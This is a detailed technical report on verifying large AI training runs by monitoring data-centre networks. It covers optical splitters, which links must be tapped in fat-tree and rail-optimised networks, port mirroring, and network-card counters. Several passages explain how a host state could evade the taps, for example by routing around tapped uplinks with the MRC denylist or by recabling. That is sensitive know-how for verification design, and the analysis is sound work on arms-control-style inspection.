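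Switches with co-packaged optics still have fibre at the faceplate that can be tapped. According to NVIDIA's manual for the Q3450-LD, users connect single-mode fibre directly to the front panel, where an inspector could install splitters as with any other switch. Each port has four lanes in each direction, so tapping every port would take 1,152 splitters. Co-packaged optics also remove multimode fibre, which is hard to tap, from these links.

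Broadcom's Bailly switch, announced in 2024, is even more convenient to tap. It has 128 ports of 400 Gb/s in the FR4 format, which uses one fibre in each direction, so 256 splitters would cover the whole switch.

Co-packaged switches are only now reaching data centres. Lockwood reports that the cloud company Lambda put the Q3450-LD into production use in June 2026, although NVIDIA still described an engineering sample of it as a prototype in its parts list that month. By August, NVIDIA's Ethernet version was in full production, and StorageReview named CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the early adopters.

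Broadcom (2025) said in October that it was shipping its newest co-packaged optics switch, the 102.4 Tb/s Davisson. Particle.news' *Broadcom Starts Shipping 102.4-Tbps Tomahawk 6 Davisson CPO Switch* reports that these were samples for early customers. The Tomahawk 6 chip inside Davisson has since reached volume production, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch*, but that doesn't mean the co-packaged version has.

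### How much light a co-packaged switch can spare

Launch powers and loss budgets for either company's optical engines are hard to find, but NVIDIA's accessory list gives indirect evidence. It includes pluggable DR4 modules that work with the Q3450-LD over up to 500 metres. The optical engine must therefore send enough light for a DR4 module to receive its signal, and must be able to receive the module's signal in return.

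The data sheet for NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s DR4 module, which fits the description on that list, gives a minimum launch power of 2.5 dBm per lane and a minimum received power of −1.0 dBm. The difference is 3.5 dB, half a decibel more than the 400 Gb/s standard allows. On a 500-metre link with four connections, a 90/10 tap would leave a margin of about 1.1 dB. This figure is approximate because NVIDIA describes the minimum launch power as informative. The optical engine's margin could also be different.

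The copy is still faint. The module's signal has an amplitude of 2 to 5 dBm, stronger than nacicankaya assumed, but a 90/10 tap would pass on only −8 to −5 dBm, less than the −4.8 dBm that the best published PIN receiver for 200 Gb/s lanes needs. An 80/20 tap would supply −5 to −2 dBm and leave the production link about 0.6 dB of margin. Some of these links could then work without an amplifier, but with little margin on either leg.

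### Linear-drive optics

A conventional pluggable module contains a signal processor that cleans up the signal in each direction. Linear-drive modules leave it out to save power and reduce delay, and rely on the processors in the switch and the network card instead. In 2025 a group of manufacturers called the LPO MSA completed a specification for such modules, with 100 Gb/s lanes on single-mode fibre, as Lightwave's *LPO MSA releases Linear Pluggable Optical Modules specification* (2025) reports. (LPO stands for linear pluggable optics. An MSA, or multi-source agreement, is a design that several companies agree to follow.)

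A splitter still fits into this fibre, but its effect is harder to predict. With conventional modules, standards set separate limits for the electrical and optical parts of a link, so an engineer can check a tap against the optical budget alone. In a fully linear link, the signal stays analogue from one host chip to the other. OIF (2023), an industry standards group, explains that the chips have to compensate for losses on both circuit boards as well as in the fibre. A splitter adds to the fibre loss and so reduces the margin shared by the electrical and optical parts.

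The electrical path also differs between switch ports, so two links with the same modules and the same length of fibre might tolerate different taps, and the verifier would have to test each one. The verifier's receiver would also have to correct distortion from the sender's circuit board, which a conventional module would have removed.

Dell suggests starting with linear modules only in the network cards, where the electrical path is short and uniform, and keeping conventional modules in the switches. This would limit the variation. Linear optics are also still a small part of the problem. Converge Digest described them as in early trials in September 2025, when the LPO MSA released a second specification, and IEEE's *Linear Pluggable Optics* (2026) predicts that they will take only a small share of the 800 Gb/s market.

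### Google's TPU pods

Google builds its pods from cubes of 64 TPUs. Copper connects the chips in a cube, and fibres connect the cubes through optical circuit switches. Both directions of a link share one fibre and one wavelength, which halves the number of switch ports Google needs. However, the switches and the circulators that separate the two directions leave little light for a splitter.

nacicankaya expects a tap to need extra circulators. A fused splitter with four ports might avoid them, because light from each direction comes out of a different monitor port, but it would still take light from the link. Google could change to modules that use one fibre for each direction, but it would then need twice as many switch ports for the same number of links. nacicankaya suggests that faster modules could offset this by carrying the same traffic over fewer links.

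Optical equipment maker Ciena (2026) proposes "coherent-lite" optics to overcome the loss in optical circuit switches. Coherent receivers mix the incoming light with light from a local laser, so they can detect much weaker signals. This sensitivity could also compensate for the light lost to a tap, but the verifier would need a coherent receiver too.

If each of the 9,000 or so TPUs in a large pod matched the speed that Lucid Computing assumed for a GPU, the pod could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. One copper-connected cube would need about 12 years, so the run would have to use more than one cube. Evidence of it would then cross the fibres between cubes, which makes a pod less closed to tapping than a copper rack. The obstacle is finding enough light in those fibres to copy the signal.

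### Fibre inside the rack

Optical links may replace copper in scale-up networks, because copper's short reach limits how many accelerators a company can connect. In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI founded a group to standardise optical replacements, according to Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) MSA Aims to Standardize Scale-Up Links*. An opinion column, Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Will Dominate Scale-Up*, predicts that optics will replace copper in these networks within five years. If that happens, the traffic that passive taps now miss will move onto fibre.

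According to Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect v1.0 Brings NRZ DWDM to AI Scale-Up*, the group's first specification also sends both directions down one fibre, but at different wavelengths. Ordinary filters can therefore separate the two directions without circulators. Each direction has four wavelengths, so one splitter copies four lanes. The lanes use two-level signalling, which needs less light than PAM4 at the same symbol rate.

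According to Semiconductor Engineering, the specification allows 2.5 dB of loss between the faceplates of the two trays. With two connections and 100 metres of fibre, a 90/10 tap would leave about 1.0 dB of that allowance. With four connections it would leave 0.3 dB, which one dirty connector could use up. Even if the link tolerated the tap, recording the traffic would still be a problem, because one GB200 rack's NVLink capacity is already five times the scale-out capacity of the whole 256-accelerator unit.

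Manufacturers have little reason to leave extra light for a tap. The column estimates that about 99% of the laser's light is lost before it reaches the detector, mostly inside the optical engines and their connectors. Making up for a 90/10 tap would take about 19% more laser power, and lasers are among the most expensive parts of the link. States that wanted to tap these networks would need to ask for that extra power while the designs can still change.

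## Which links must be tapped in fat-tree and rail-optimised networks?

To see all the traffic between two groups of accelerators, a verifier must tap every link that could carry data from one group to the other. The operator's switch wiring determines which links these are. In the layout that NVIDIA recommends for training, hundreds of accelerators can exchange gradients without sending anything through the upper levels of the network, so taps there would miss the exchange.

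### Counting the links in a fat tree

A fat tree, also called a folded Clos network, is a network of switches arranged in tiers. Servers plug into leaf switches, leaf switches connect to spine switches and, in large networks, spine switches connect to a third tier of core switches. A full fat tree gives every switch below the top tier as many links up as down, so each level has the same total capacity. This avoids the bottleneck that an ordinary tree would have at the few links near the top.

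*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of a three-tier network built from switches with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Each leaf switch has 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for uplinks. A pod has 32 leaf switches, so it holds 1,024 accelerators if each has one port. The core switches can join 64 pods, or 65,536 accelerators. Leaf and spine switches have as many links going up as down, so there are 65,536 links between accelerators and leaf switches, the same number between leaf and spine, and the same number between spine and core.

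Data goes up only as many switch tiers as it needs to reach its destination, then comes back down. It crosses two links between accelerators on the same leaf switch, up to four within a pod, and six between pods. Taps on the server links therefore capture all scale-out traffic, taps between leaf and spine capture only traffic between different leaf switches, and taps between spine and core capture only traffic between pods.

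A packet that crosses a level goes up through it once and comes down once, so the verifier can copy every such packet by tapping only the upward direction. An 800 Gb/s link with 100 Gb/s lanes has eight fibres each way, so tapping one direction takes 524,288 splitters per level instead of about a million.

nacicankaya expects the number of taps to increase further down the network. In a full fat tree it stays the same, but many operators save money by installing fewer links at the top. In the 24,000-GPU cluster that Meta described in its 2024 report on Llama 3, the top level had only a seventh of the capacity of the level below.

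### The cut rule

A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no path between two groups of machines. Taps reveal all communication between the groups only if they cover every link of a cut, because data can take any path that remains untapped.

The verifier only has to tap the links around one of the two groups. In the 65,536-accelerator network, that takes eight scale-out taps for an eight-accelerator server and 1,024 for a pod.

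The cut also has to include every other network that the group uses. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* guide for its Rubin generation, each eight-GPU server has eight 800 Gb/s ports for scale-out, and a separate card provides up to 800 Gb/s for storage and management. If the verifier tapped only the scale-out ports, the servers could exchange gradients over the storage network at up to an eighth of the speed. An undeclared cable would also let traffic bypass the taps.

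### A gradient exchange on rails

Operators can connect servers to leaf switches in two ways. In what AMD calls a fat tree for AI clusters, all of a server's network cards connect to the same leaf switch. Meta's Llama 3 cluster used this layout, with two eight-GPU servers on each leaf switch. In a rail-optimised network, an accelerator's position in the server determines which leaf switch it connects to. Accelerator 1 of every server connects to leaf switch 1, accelerator 2 to leaf switch 2, and so on, according to Juniper's *Rail Optimized Fabric*. The accelerators that share a position form a rail.

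The 256-accelerator unit has 32 servers, so a rail-optimised version needs eight leaf switches, each connected to 32 accelerators. Suppose the unit is training a model with 8 billion weights and every accelerator has its own copy. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is 16 GB.

The accelerators in each server first sum their gradients over NVLink, so that each holds the server's total for an eighth of the model, or 2 GB. Each accelerator then combines its share with those of its 31 counterparts on the same rail. In a common method, the 32 accelerators form a ring and each passes data to the next. Each accelerator sends 3.9 GB in total, and the whole unit sends 992 GB. The accelerators in each server then share the results over NVLink.

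All 992 GB cross the server links, but none of it goes above the leaf switches, so taps on the unit's 256 leaf uplinks would record nothing. The operator could change this just by recabling the same servers and switches in AMD's fat-tree layout. Each leaf switch would then serve four complete servers, every fourth server in the ring would send its data to another leaf switch, and the uplink taps would record 248 GB.

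Some of the exchange becomes visible when the job spans several units. With four units, each ring has 128 accelerators, and only one accelerator per rail in each unit sends data to the next unit. Each unit sends about 32 GB up through its leaf switches. Together, the four units send 127 GB this way, about 3% of the 4,064 GB that cross the server links.

That 3% still includes almost every gradient, first as a running total and later as the final sum. But a total can combine gradients from up to 128 servers, and to check it the verifier would have to rerun the training step for every server that contributed. The operator could arrange the exchange differently, but without compression each unit would still have to send out its own total for the whole model, which is at least 16 GB.

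The groups of servers that can communicate without going through the spine are getting bigger. NVIDIA still used 32 servers per unit for the B200, but a version of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the B300 gives 64, and the Rubin version gives 72, or 576 accelerators. That many accelerators, the same number as in an NVL576 rack, could complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 50 days. If the operator kept all traffic between servers on the rails, taps above the leaf switches would capture none of the gradient exchange.

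*Rail-only* (2023) proposes removing the links between rails and giving each rail its own Clos network. Data could then move between rails only inside a server, over NVLink. The verifier would still need taps in all eight networks to separate two groups of servers. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the proposal rests on an analysis of training a 175-billion-weight model, in which 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no traffic. The designers of the Japanese cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2025) considered the rail-only results but chose a rail-optimised network with 16 leaf and 8 spine switches.

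### Coverage at each level

The table compares tap locations in the 65,536-accelerator network. The last column shows how long 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take on the largest group of accelerators that can communicate without crossing a tap, at the speed Lucid Computing assumes.

| Tapped links | Number of links | Largest group inside the taps | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
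| Server to leaf | 65,536 | 8 accelerators (one server) | 10 years |
| Leaf to spine, fat-tree wiring | 65,536 | 32 accelerators | 2.5 years |
| Leaf to spine, rail wiring | 65,536 | 256 accelerators | 113 days |
| Spine to core, rails mixed at the spine | 65,536 | 1,024 accelerators | 28 days |
| Spine to core, rails separate at the spine | 65,536 | 8,192 accelerators | 3.5 days |
| Building edge | 1 to 50 | 65,536 accelerators | 11 hours |

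The group of 8,192 accelerators comes from a design in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's Ethernet network for AI clusters. In the three-tier version, the spine switches also keep the rails apart, and the rails meet only in the third tier, the core. Each group of 1,024 accelerators below the core has one accelerator from each of 1,024 servers. NVLink inside the servers joins eight of these groups, so all 8,192 accelerators can communicate without using the core.

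The building-edge figures are nacicankaya's traffic estimate, scaled to this network. The lower figure is enough for text answers at full speed, and the upper one allows for 100 times as much traffic. For comparison, NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s uplinks for a B300 installation.

In this network, the server links give the best coverage for the same number of taps, but they are also the most likely to be copper or multimode fibre. nacicankaya expects the links between leaf and spine to be the lowest practical place to tap within a unit. The server row also changes in a rack where NVLink connects 72 GPUs, because the whole rack acts as one server. Cisco counts 144 ports of 400 Gb/s to tap on a GB300 rack connected to two parallel networks.

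An agreement's training limit determines how large an untapped group the verifier can accept. For the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, every time in the table is a tenth as long. Taps between leaf and spine in a rail-optimised network would leave untapped groups that could reach that limit in 11 days.

### Packet spraying and parallel planes

Traditional RDMA sends all the packets of a connection along one path so that they arrive in order, as *OpenRDMA* (2026) explains. Switches usually choose the path from a hash of the connection's addresses and port numbers. A single tap can therefore copy the whole transfer, but only if it is on that path.

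Newer networks spread each transfer over many links, a technique called packet spraying. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), an extension of RoCE that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Araujo and colleagues, the sending network card typically picks 128 to 256 paths for a connection and uses a different one for each packet. In NVIDIA's Spectrum-X, the switches do much of the spraying through adaptive routing. For each packet, a switch checks the queues at its outgoing ports and picks a port with one of the shortest queues.

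Many of these networks also have several planes, which are separate networks running in parallel. An 800 Gb/s network card can have eight 100 Gb/s ports, each connected to a different plane. The 64-port switch can then work as a switch with 512 slower ports, so two tiers are enough to connect 131,072 accelerators. Each leaf switch serves 256 accelerators instead of 32, so more traffic can stay below the spine.

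This arrangement has about a million links at each of its two levels, but it doesn't need more splitters per accelerator, because each 100 Gb/s link uses only one fibre in each direction. As in breakout mode, each fibre carries whole packets. However, a cut has to include all eight planes, because if the verifier missed one, an eighth of the capacity would remain untapped.

A verifier should expect spraying in the largest new clusters. OpenAI uses MRC in all its largest GB200 clusters, including the one in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft uses it in its Fairwater data centres. Khashab and colleagues say that Spectrum-X connects more than a million GPUs in customers' clusters. NVIDIA's B300 design has two planes, as did Alibaba's HPN network, designed by 2024. An inspector could still encounter the older single-path networks of the H100 generation in existing clusters.

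### What a partial set of taps recovers

Suppose an accelerator in the eight-plane network sends 1 GB to another leaf group, in about 250,000 packets of 4 kB. It can use 2,048 leaf uplinks, 256 in each plane, and MRC picks 256 of the 2,048 at random.

| Uplinks tapped | With a single path | With spraying over 256 paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2,048 | Whole transfer 0.05% of the time, otherwise nothing | About 4 MB an eighth of the time, otherwise nothing |
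| 10% | Whole transfer a tenth of the time, otherwise nothing | About 100 MB almost every time |
| All but one | Whole transfer 99.95% of the time, otherwise nothing | Whole transfer seven-eighths of the time, otherwise 99.6% of it |

These are calculated averages for an honest sender. Spraying makes a partial set of taps much more likely to catch some of a transfer and much less likely to catch all of it.

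Scattered packets can still be useful evidence. In ordinary RoCE, only the first packet of a multi-packet write includes the memory address, so it is hard to place a packet from the middle. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) specifies that every MRC data packet includes its address. The verifier can then compare a single packet with a rerun if the host state has declared which tensor was at that address. But the verifier can't check a hash of the whole transfer if any packet is missing. Acknowledgements can also return through a different plane, so a tap may record data without any sign that it arrived.

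The bigger problem is that the host state chooses the paths. MRC has a denylist that lets operators avoid broken links, and a host state could use it to avoid tapped ones. If 10% of the uplinks were tapped, the verifier would then capture none of the transfer instead of 100 MB, and the host state would lose only about a tenth of its uplink capacity.

The verifier has some ways to notice this. In OpenAI's version of MRC, each packet leaves the server with its full route in the destination address, so a tap on the server link could show whether the sender was avoiding certain uplinks. Khashab and colleagues report that adaptive routing normally spreads traffic so evenly that operators treat an imbalance as a sign of a fault. The verifier could look for such an imbalance, but would need traffic counts for the untapped links, and those counts come from the host state's switches.

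nacicankaya's design, which splits every link and records one at random, avoids the problem. On a network with spraying, each recording would contain small pieces of many transfers. To record one complete transfer, the verifier would have to capture all eight ports of a network card at the same time, before the packets spread out. That would take eight synchronised optical switches. A single switch would still be enough to collect readable packets, whereas a 400G-DR4 link needs four.

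## What switch port mirroring delivers and what it drops

Port mirroring works on the copper and multimode links that are hard to tap, because the switch turns the signal into packets before copying anything. It takes no light from the link and doesn't require unplugging production cables. Zhang and Moore (2007) point out in *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring* that most managed switches include mirroring at no extra cost and let operators configure it remotely. A host state could probably start mirroring within days on Ethernet switches with a free port, whereas manufacturers would need years to make all the optical switches for nacicankaya's scale-out taps.

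With port mirroring, the verifier has to rely on the host state's switches, which the host state could reconfigure to hide traffic. Mirroring also loses data even when everyone is honest.

### How a switch copies packets

The operator sets up a mirror session, which specifies the source ports, the direction (packets arriving, leaving or both) and the destination. A filter can limit the session to packets with certain addresses or protocols. The switch can trim each copy to keep only the beginning of the packet. Cumulus Linux, an operating system for Ethernet switches, accepts any trimmed length that is a multiple of 4 bytes, up to 4,088, according to NVIDIA's *SPAN and ERSPAN*. Some switches can also copy only a sample of packets, such as one in every thousand.

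*Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) mathematically models how a programmable switch mirrors packets. The switch's program marks a packet for mirroring, and the chip duplicates it. The copies queue in a buffer and later merge with the normal packets. The merge can lose copies but never normal packets.

The simplest destination for mirrored packets is a monitor port on the same switch, with a recorder plugged into it. Sending copies beyond that switch is harder because each one keeps the original packet's destination address. The next switch would forward the copy to that address, as *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN* (2019) explains.

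### The ERSPAN format

ERSPAN solves the address problem by putting each copy inside a new packet addressed to a collector, the machine that receives the copies. *Cisco Systems' Encapsulated Remote Switch Port Analyzer (ERSPAN)* (Foschiano, Ghosh and Mehta, 2017) describes three versions. In all three, the new packet starts with a 14-byte Ethernet header, a 20-byte IP header and a 4- or 8-byte header for GRE, a general format for carrying one packet inside another. Types II and III then add a header of their own.

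| Version | Headers added | Sequence number | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 38 bytes | No | No |
| Type II | 50 bytes | Yes | No |
| Type III | 54 bytes, or 62 with an optional extra header | Yes | Yes |

The sequence number goes up by one with each copy in a session. If the collector receives copies 1, 2 and 4, copy 3 was lost on the way. But if the switch drops a copy before numbering it, the sequence has no gap.

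The timestamp records when the switch handled the packet, so delays on the way to the collector don't affect it. Its basic units are 100 microseconds or 100 nanoseconds, and the optional header allows units of one nanosecond. At 800 Gb/s, about 2,400 packets of 4,096 bytes can arrive in 100 microseconds, and two or three in 100 nanoseconds.

Types II and III also have a bit that shows whether the switch trimmed the copy. Like Type I, the format in NVIDIA's Cumulus manual has no separate ERSPAN header, so a verifier who needs timestamps has to check what a particular switch sends. The collector should also unpack the copies itself. NVIDIA's *Configure ERSPAN to a Cumulus Linux Switch* warns that if another Cumulus switch unpacks them, that switch's processor has to do the work.

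### How many monitor ports the copies need

A switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s can carry 51.2 Tb/s in each direction, and one monitor port can take 1/64 of that. The mirroring session should copy packets only as they arrive, because copying them again as they leave would send most packets to the recorder twice. *Duplicate detection methodology for IP network traffic analysis* (2013) describes this problem.

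If every packet is 4,096 bytes long and the switch keeps the first 128 bytes, each copy is 178 bytes with its 50 bytes of Type II headers, or 4.3% of the original. A switch at full load would then produce about 2.2 Tb/s of copies, which fits on three monitor ports.

The copies only just fit on three monitor ports. Each copy also gets a new 4-byte checksum, and Ethernet needs 20 bytes of preamble and gap for every packet, so a copy takes up 202 bytes on the wire, compared with 4,116 for the original. If the other 61 ports are full, the copies use 99.8% of the monitor ports' capacity. Type III with nanosecond timestamps would need a fourth port.

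The table gives calculated results for Type II when all the production ports are full.

| What the switch copies | Monitor ports needed, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Whole 4,096-byte packets | 33 |
| First 128 bytes of 4,096-byte packets | 3 |
| First 64 bytes of 4,096-byte packets | 3 |
| First 128 bytes of 1,500-byte packets | 8 |
| First 128 bytes of 4,096-byte packets, from 32 accelerator ports only | 2 |
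| One whole 4,096-byte packet in 10,000 | 1, less than 1% full |

Mirroring all traffic would take up more than half the switch's ports. Truncating each copied packet to 64 bytes instead of 128 doesn't reduce the number of ports needed, because the added headers already make up much of each copy.

Truncation also removes nearly all the content. An ordinary RoCE packet has 54 to 70 bytes of headers, so a 128-byte copy includes 58 to 74 bytes of data, or about 30 to 37 numbers of 16 bits each. The verifier could compare these with the numbers from a rerun but couldn't check a hash of the whole packet. NVIDIA's Spectrum Ethernet switches default to 64 bytes, which is enough for the main headers and little else.

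The row for 32 accelerator ports applies to a leaf switch with 32 accelerators below it and 32 uplinks. If the operator mirrors the accelerator ports on every leaf switch, the spine and core switches don't need mirroring. But such a leaf switch has no spare ports, so the operator would have to give up two uplinks, a sixteenth of the switch's capacity to the spine.

### Sampled mirroring and sFlow

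nacicankaya's design records 0.01% of scale-out capacity. On this switch that is about 5 Gb/s, less than 1% of one monitor port, so mirroring has ample capacity for a sample of that size. The operator could also imitate the optical switch in nacicankaya's design by mirroring one port at a time and changing it at random. The recorder would then get longer stretches of each transfer than it would from packets picked at random across the whole switch.

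Many switches already support sFlow, a standard for random packet sampling. *Planck* (Rasley, Stephens and colleagues, 2014) explains that sFlow typically removes a packet's payload and adds information such as the sampling rate and output port. The samples leave through the switch's own processor, which limited one 10 Gb/s IBM switch to about 300 samples a second. A fully loaded 51.2 Tb/s switch handles about 1.6 billion 4,096-byte packets a second, so 300 samples a second would be about one packet in five million.

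That is too few samples to find a particular tensor, but it can be enough to estimate volume. Rasley and colleagues give the error as about 196/√s per cent, where s is the number of samples. If all 300 samples per second come from one link, the estimate of that link's load is off by about 11% after one second and 0.2% after an hour. sFlow could help check a bandwidth cap, and its headers would show which machines were communicating.

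### Measured loss and delay

Zhang and Moore compared mirroring with a passive tap. They put a fibre splitter on a 1 Gb/s link between two switches and mirrored both directions of the same link to one 1 Gb/s monitor port. With 1,500-byte packets and a combined load of 60 to 70% of the monitor port's capacity, the mirror lost no packets. When they raised the load to about 1.36 Gb/s, it lost 27% of the packets on both a Cisco and an HP switch, close to the 26% that could not have fitted through the port.

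Mirroring changed the order of packets even when it dropped none. At the lower load, 17 to 21% of the large packets came out of order, nearly always because the mirror had to merge the two directions of traffic. At the higher load, the Cisco switch delivered copies an average of 2.4 milliseconds late.

Rasley and colleagues deliberately overloaded a monitor port to sample many ports at once. On a 10 Gb/s switch, copies arrived within 0.15 milliseconds when the network was otherwise idle, but the median delay rose to about 3.5 milliseconds under overload. The switch took packets from competing flows roughly in turn, so no flow disappeared from the sample.

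The copies also used buffer space that production traffic needed. Average production losses stayed below 0.12%, but even that could be a problem for RDMA.

NVIDIA's *Port Mirroring* describes the same conflict on Spectrum switches. By default, the switch drops copies when the monitor port is full and leaves production traffic alone. If the operator turns this setting off, the switch keeps the copies, which can fill its buffers and make it drop production packets. Flow control does not apply to the monitor port, so a slow recorder can't signal the switch to pause.

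There seem to be no published tests of this kind at 400 or 800 Gb/s. A buffer of a given size empties faster at those speeds, which should shorten the delays, but it also fills faster. If all the ports received data at full speed and the switch mirrored whole packets to one port, a 100 MB buffer would fill in about 16 microseconds, much less time than a gradient exchange takes. Operators therefore have to plan enough monitor port capacity for the bursts in training traffic, even if the links are idle most of the time.

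The recorder can lose packets too. *AMON* (2015) reports that monitoring software missed up to 1.5% of the packets from four 10 Gb/s mirror ports at an internet exchange point in Chicago.

A delay of a few milliseconds matters little when the verifier is matching a tensor to a training step that lasts several seconds. Missing packets are more serious, because they rule out hash checks on whole transfers. Sequence numbers in the original packets can show where the gaps are. With packet spraying, though, the verifier has to combine records from many switches to tell which packets the capture missed.

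Packet spraying also makes it harder to tell which port a packet used. In Rasley and colleagues' system, mirrored packets carried no port information, so the collector inferred the port from each packet's addresses and the switch's routing rules. That works only when the route is predictable. ERSPAN Types II and III can include the port number, although its format varies between switches.

### What a mirror can't show

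A passive tap copies everything on the fibre, but a mirror copies only what the switch treats as a packet. Ports normally act on pause frames, which stop and restart senders, and then discard them, so these frames don't reach the mirror. The mirror also omits the filler between packets and the error-correction data. These signals reveal little about a computation, but an inspector looking for hidden messages would want them.

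Switches usually discard damaged packets before copying them. ERSPAN Types I and II also remove each packet's original checksum, and Foschiano and colleagues say both types rely on the assumption that only undamaged packets are mirrored. Type III can mark a packet as damaged, but only if the switch copies it.

A mirrored copy does not prove delivery, because a mirror can also show packets that never left the switch. Some Extreme Networks switches copy outbound packets at an early stage and may drop the originals later, according to the company's *Considerations for SLX 9150, SLX 9250, Extreme 8520*.

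Some Ethernet switches offer mirror-on-drop, which reports production packets the switch discarded, usually with the reason. This can help a verifier explain why a packet never arrived. Mirror-on-drop wouldn't recover mirrored copies lost because the monitor port was full, since those copies would still need a port with room for them.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand switches

Limits on mirror sessions can matter as much as bandwidth. An older manual, Cumulus Networks' *SPAN and ERSPAN*, lists a limit of eight monitor ports for switches with NVIDIA's Spectrum-2 and Spectrum-3 chips. For Broadcom switches, it lists a limit of four sessions, with at most four source ports in each direction, far too few to cover a leaf switch. The limits may differ on switches from Arista and other companies that run their own software on Broadcom's newer Tomahawk chips, so a verifier would have to check each model.

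The same manual allows only one source interface in each ERSPAN session. NVIDIA's newer Cumulus manual numbers its sessions from 0 to 7. If the one-interface rule still applied, ERSPAN could cover only eight interfaces at a time, and the operator would have to use local monitor ports to cover the whole switch. Three such ports would still be enough for 128-byte copies of 4,096-byte packets, but the copies would have no ERSPAN sequence numbers or timestamps. The recorder would have to timestamp them on arrival, after any delay in the switch.

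InfiniBand has no commonly used equivalent of ERSPAN. ERSPAN's frame-type field has codes only for Ethernet and IP packets, and the ordinary Ethernet ports on InfiniBand switches are for management, so they are much too slow to carry mirrored traffic.

Support for local mirroring is also doubtful. Lenovo Press' *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Switches* (2026) lists MLNX-OS as the operating system of NVIDIA's managed 400 Gb/s InfiniBand switch, but NVIDIA's mirroring instructions for MLNX-OS describe the behaviour of Spectrum, an Ethernet chip. The unmanaged version doesn't run MLNX-OS. NVIDIA also doesn't list mirroring among the key features of its 800 Gb/s InfiniBand switches. The chips may have an undocumented mirroring function, but a verifier can't rely on it unless NVIDIA demonstrates it. Until then, evidence from an InfiniBand network has to come from taps on the links or from the host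 state's own counters and telemetry.

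## What network-card counters and in-band telemetry report

Counters and telemetry need no splitter or monitor port, and they could provide some evidence from InfiniBand switches that may not support mirroring. We assume for now that the host state reports them honestly.

### What a network card counts

*Ethtool counters* (2023), which NVIDIA wrote for the Linux kernel documentation, lists hundreds of values that the company's cards and drivers record. The most useful ones for a verifier come from the physical port, where the card counts every byte and packet in each direction. The card also counts received packets by size, in ten ranges, and traffic by priority, in eight classes.

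The verifier has to ask for the right counters. The driver's software totals leave out RDMA traffic because it bypasses the operating system, so a verifier who relied on them could miss almost all of a gradient exchange. The physical port's counters include RDMA, and the card also has separate counters for RDMA packets and bytes.

The card also tracks the health of the link by counting the bits that error correction repaired, the raw errors on each lane, and the times the link went down or somebody removed the transceiver. Weaker light causes more errors, so comparing readings from before and after a splitter is installed would help show how much margin each lane had lost.

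Network-card counters also record signs of congestion. When a queue in an Ethernet switch gets too long, the switch can mark passing packets using explicit congestion notification (ECN). The receiving card then sends a congestion notification packet to the sender, which slows down. Oracle describes counters for marked packets received and for notifications sent, handled and ignored. AMD's *List of Available AINIC Metrics* includes similar counters for the company's AI network cards.

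Cards also count some RDMA operations. NVIDIA's cards count the write, read and atomic requests they receive (an atomic request reads and changes a value in one step). They also count completions, the notices a card gives software when an operation finishes. Programs can switch off many of these notices, so the number of completions may be well below the number of operations.

Gaps in the packet sequence can indicate loss. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Connectx-6 DX card sending CNP* recommends checking two sequence-error counters to detect packets dropped in the network. Packet spraying makes this test less reliable, because packets that take different paths often arrive out of order even when none are missing.

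### InfiniBand port counters

The InfiniBand standard defines performance-management counters for the ports of both cards and switches. These count data and packets sent and received, damaged packets, discarded packets, and link failures. Another counter, PortXmitWait, measures how long a port had data to send but couldn't send it, usually because the other end had no free buffer space. It can indicate congestion on a network that rarely drops packets.

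A central program can collect these counters from every port over the network. Software on a server can also read the counters of that server's card from files the driver provides, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Interface* (2025).

The original data counters have 32 bits and count in units of 4 bytes. They stop at their maximum, about 17 GB, and a 400 Gb/s port at full speed reaches that in 0.34 seconds. The verifier would therefore need the standard's 64-bit counters, which would take about 47 years to fill at the same speed.

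### Ten thousand readings a second

NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag* describes a sampler built into the company's 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 and 800 Gb/s ConnectX-8 cards. The card reads a chosen set of counters at regular intervals, timestamps them and stores them in its own memory until software collects them. The guide's example interval is 100 microseconds, which is 150,000 times shorter than the 15 seconds between readings in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. A 400 Gb/s port can send 5 MB in 100 microseconds, or about 1,200 packets of 4,096 bytes.

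The actual interval can be longer if the operator selects many counters. The card's memory is also limited, and in continuous mode new readings overwrite the oldest. If software collects the readings every half second, about 5,000 accumulate between collections. NVIDIA recommends room for at least twice that number, and more if the software sometimes runs late.

The sampler can also start all its counters in the same clock cycle, which makes them easier to compare. In this mode the counters stop while the card collects each sample, so a verifier who wants complete totals should use the ordinary mode.

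These records are small. Eight 64-bit counters sampled 10,000 times a second produce 640 kB/s, or 55 GB a day, excluding timestamps. The 256 scale-out cards in the running example would together produce 14 TB a day, which fits on one 20 TB drive.

Slower readings would be enough for many purposes. A counter keeps a running total, so even hourly readings include every burst, although they don't show when each one happened.

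### What the totals leave out

A byte counter doesn't record where the bytes went. In the earlier example of training on rails, each accelerator sends 3.88 GB per step when the job covers one unit and 3.97 GB when it covers four. That 2.4% difference would hardly reveal on the card's counter that the job had become four times as large. Counters on the leaf switches' uplinks would reveal it, because each unit's uplink traffic would rise from nothing to about 32 GB per step.

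Software can assign separate counters to individual RDMA connections, but several connections may share one set of counters. NVIDIA notes that a shared counter holds the connections' combined total, which can't be separated by connection afterwards.

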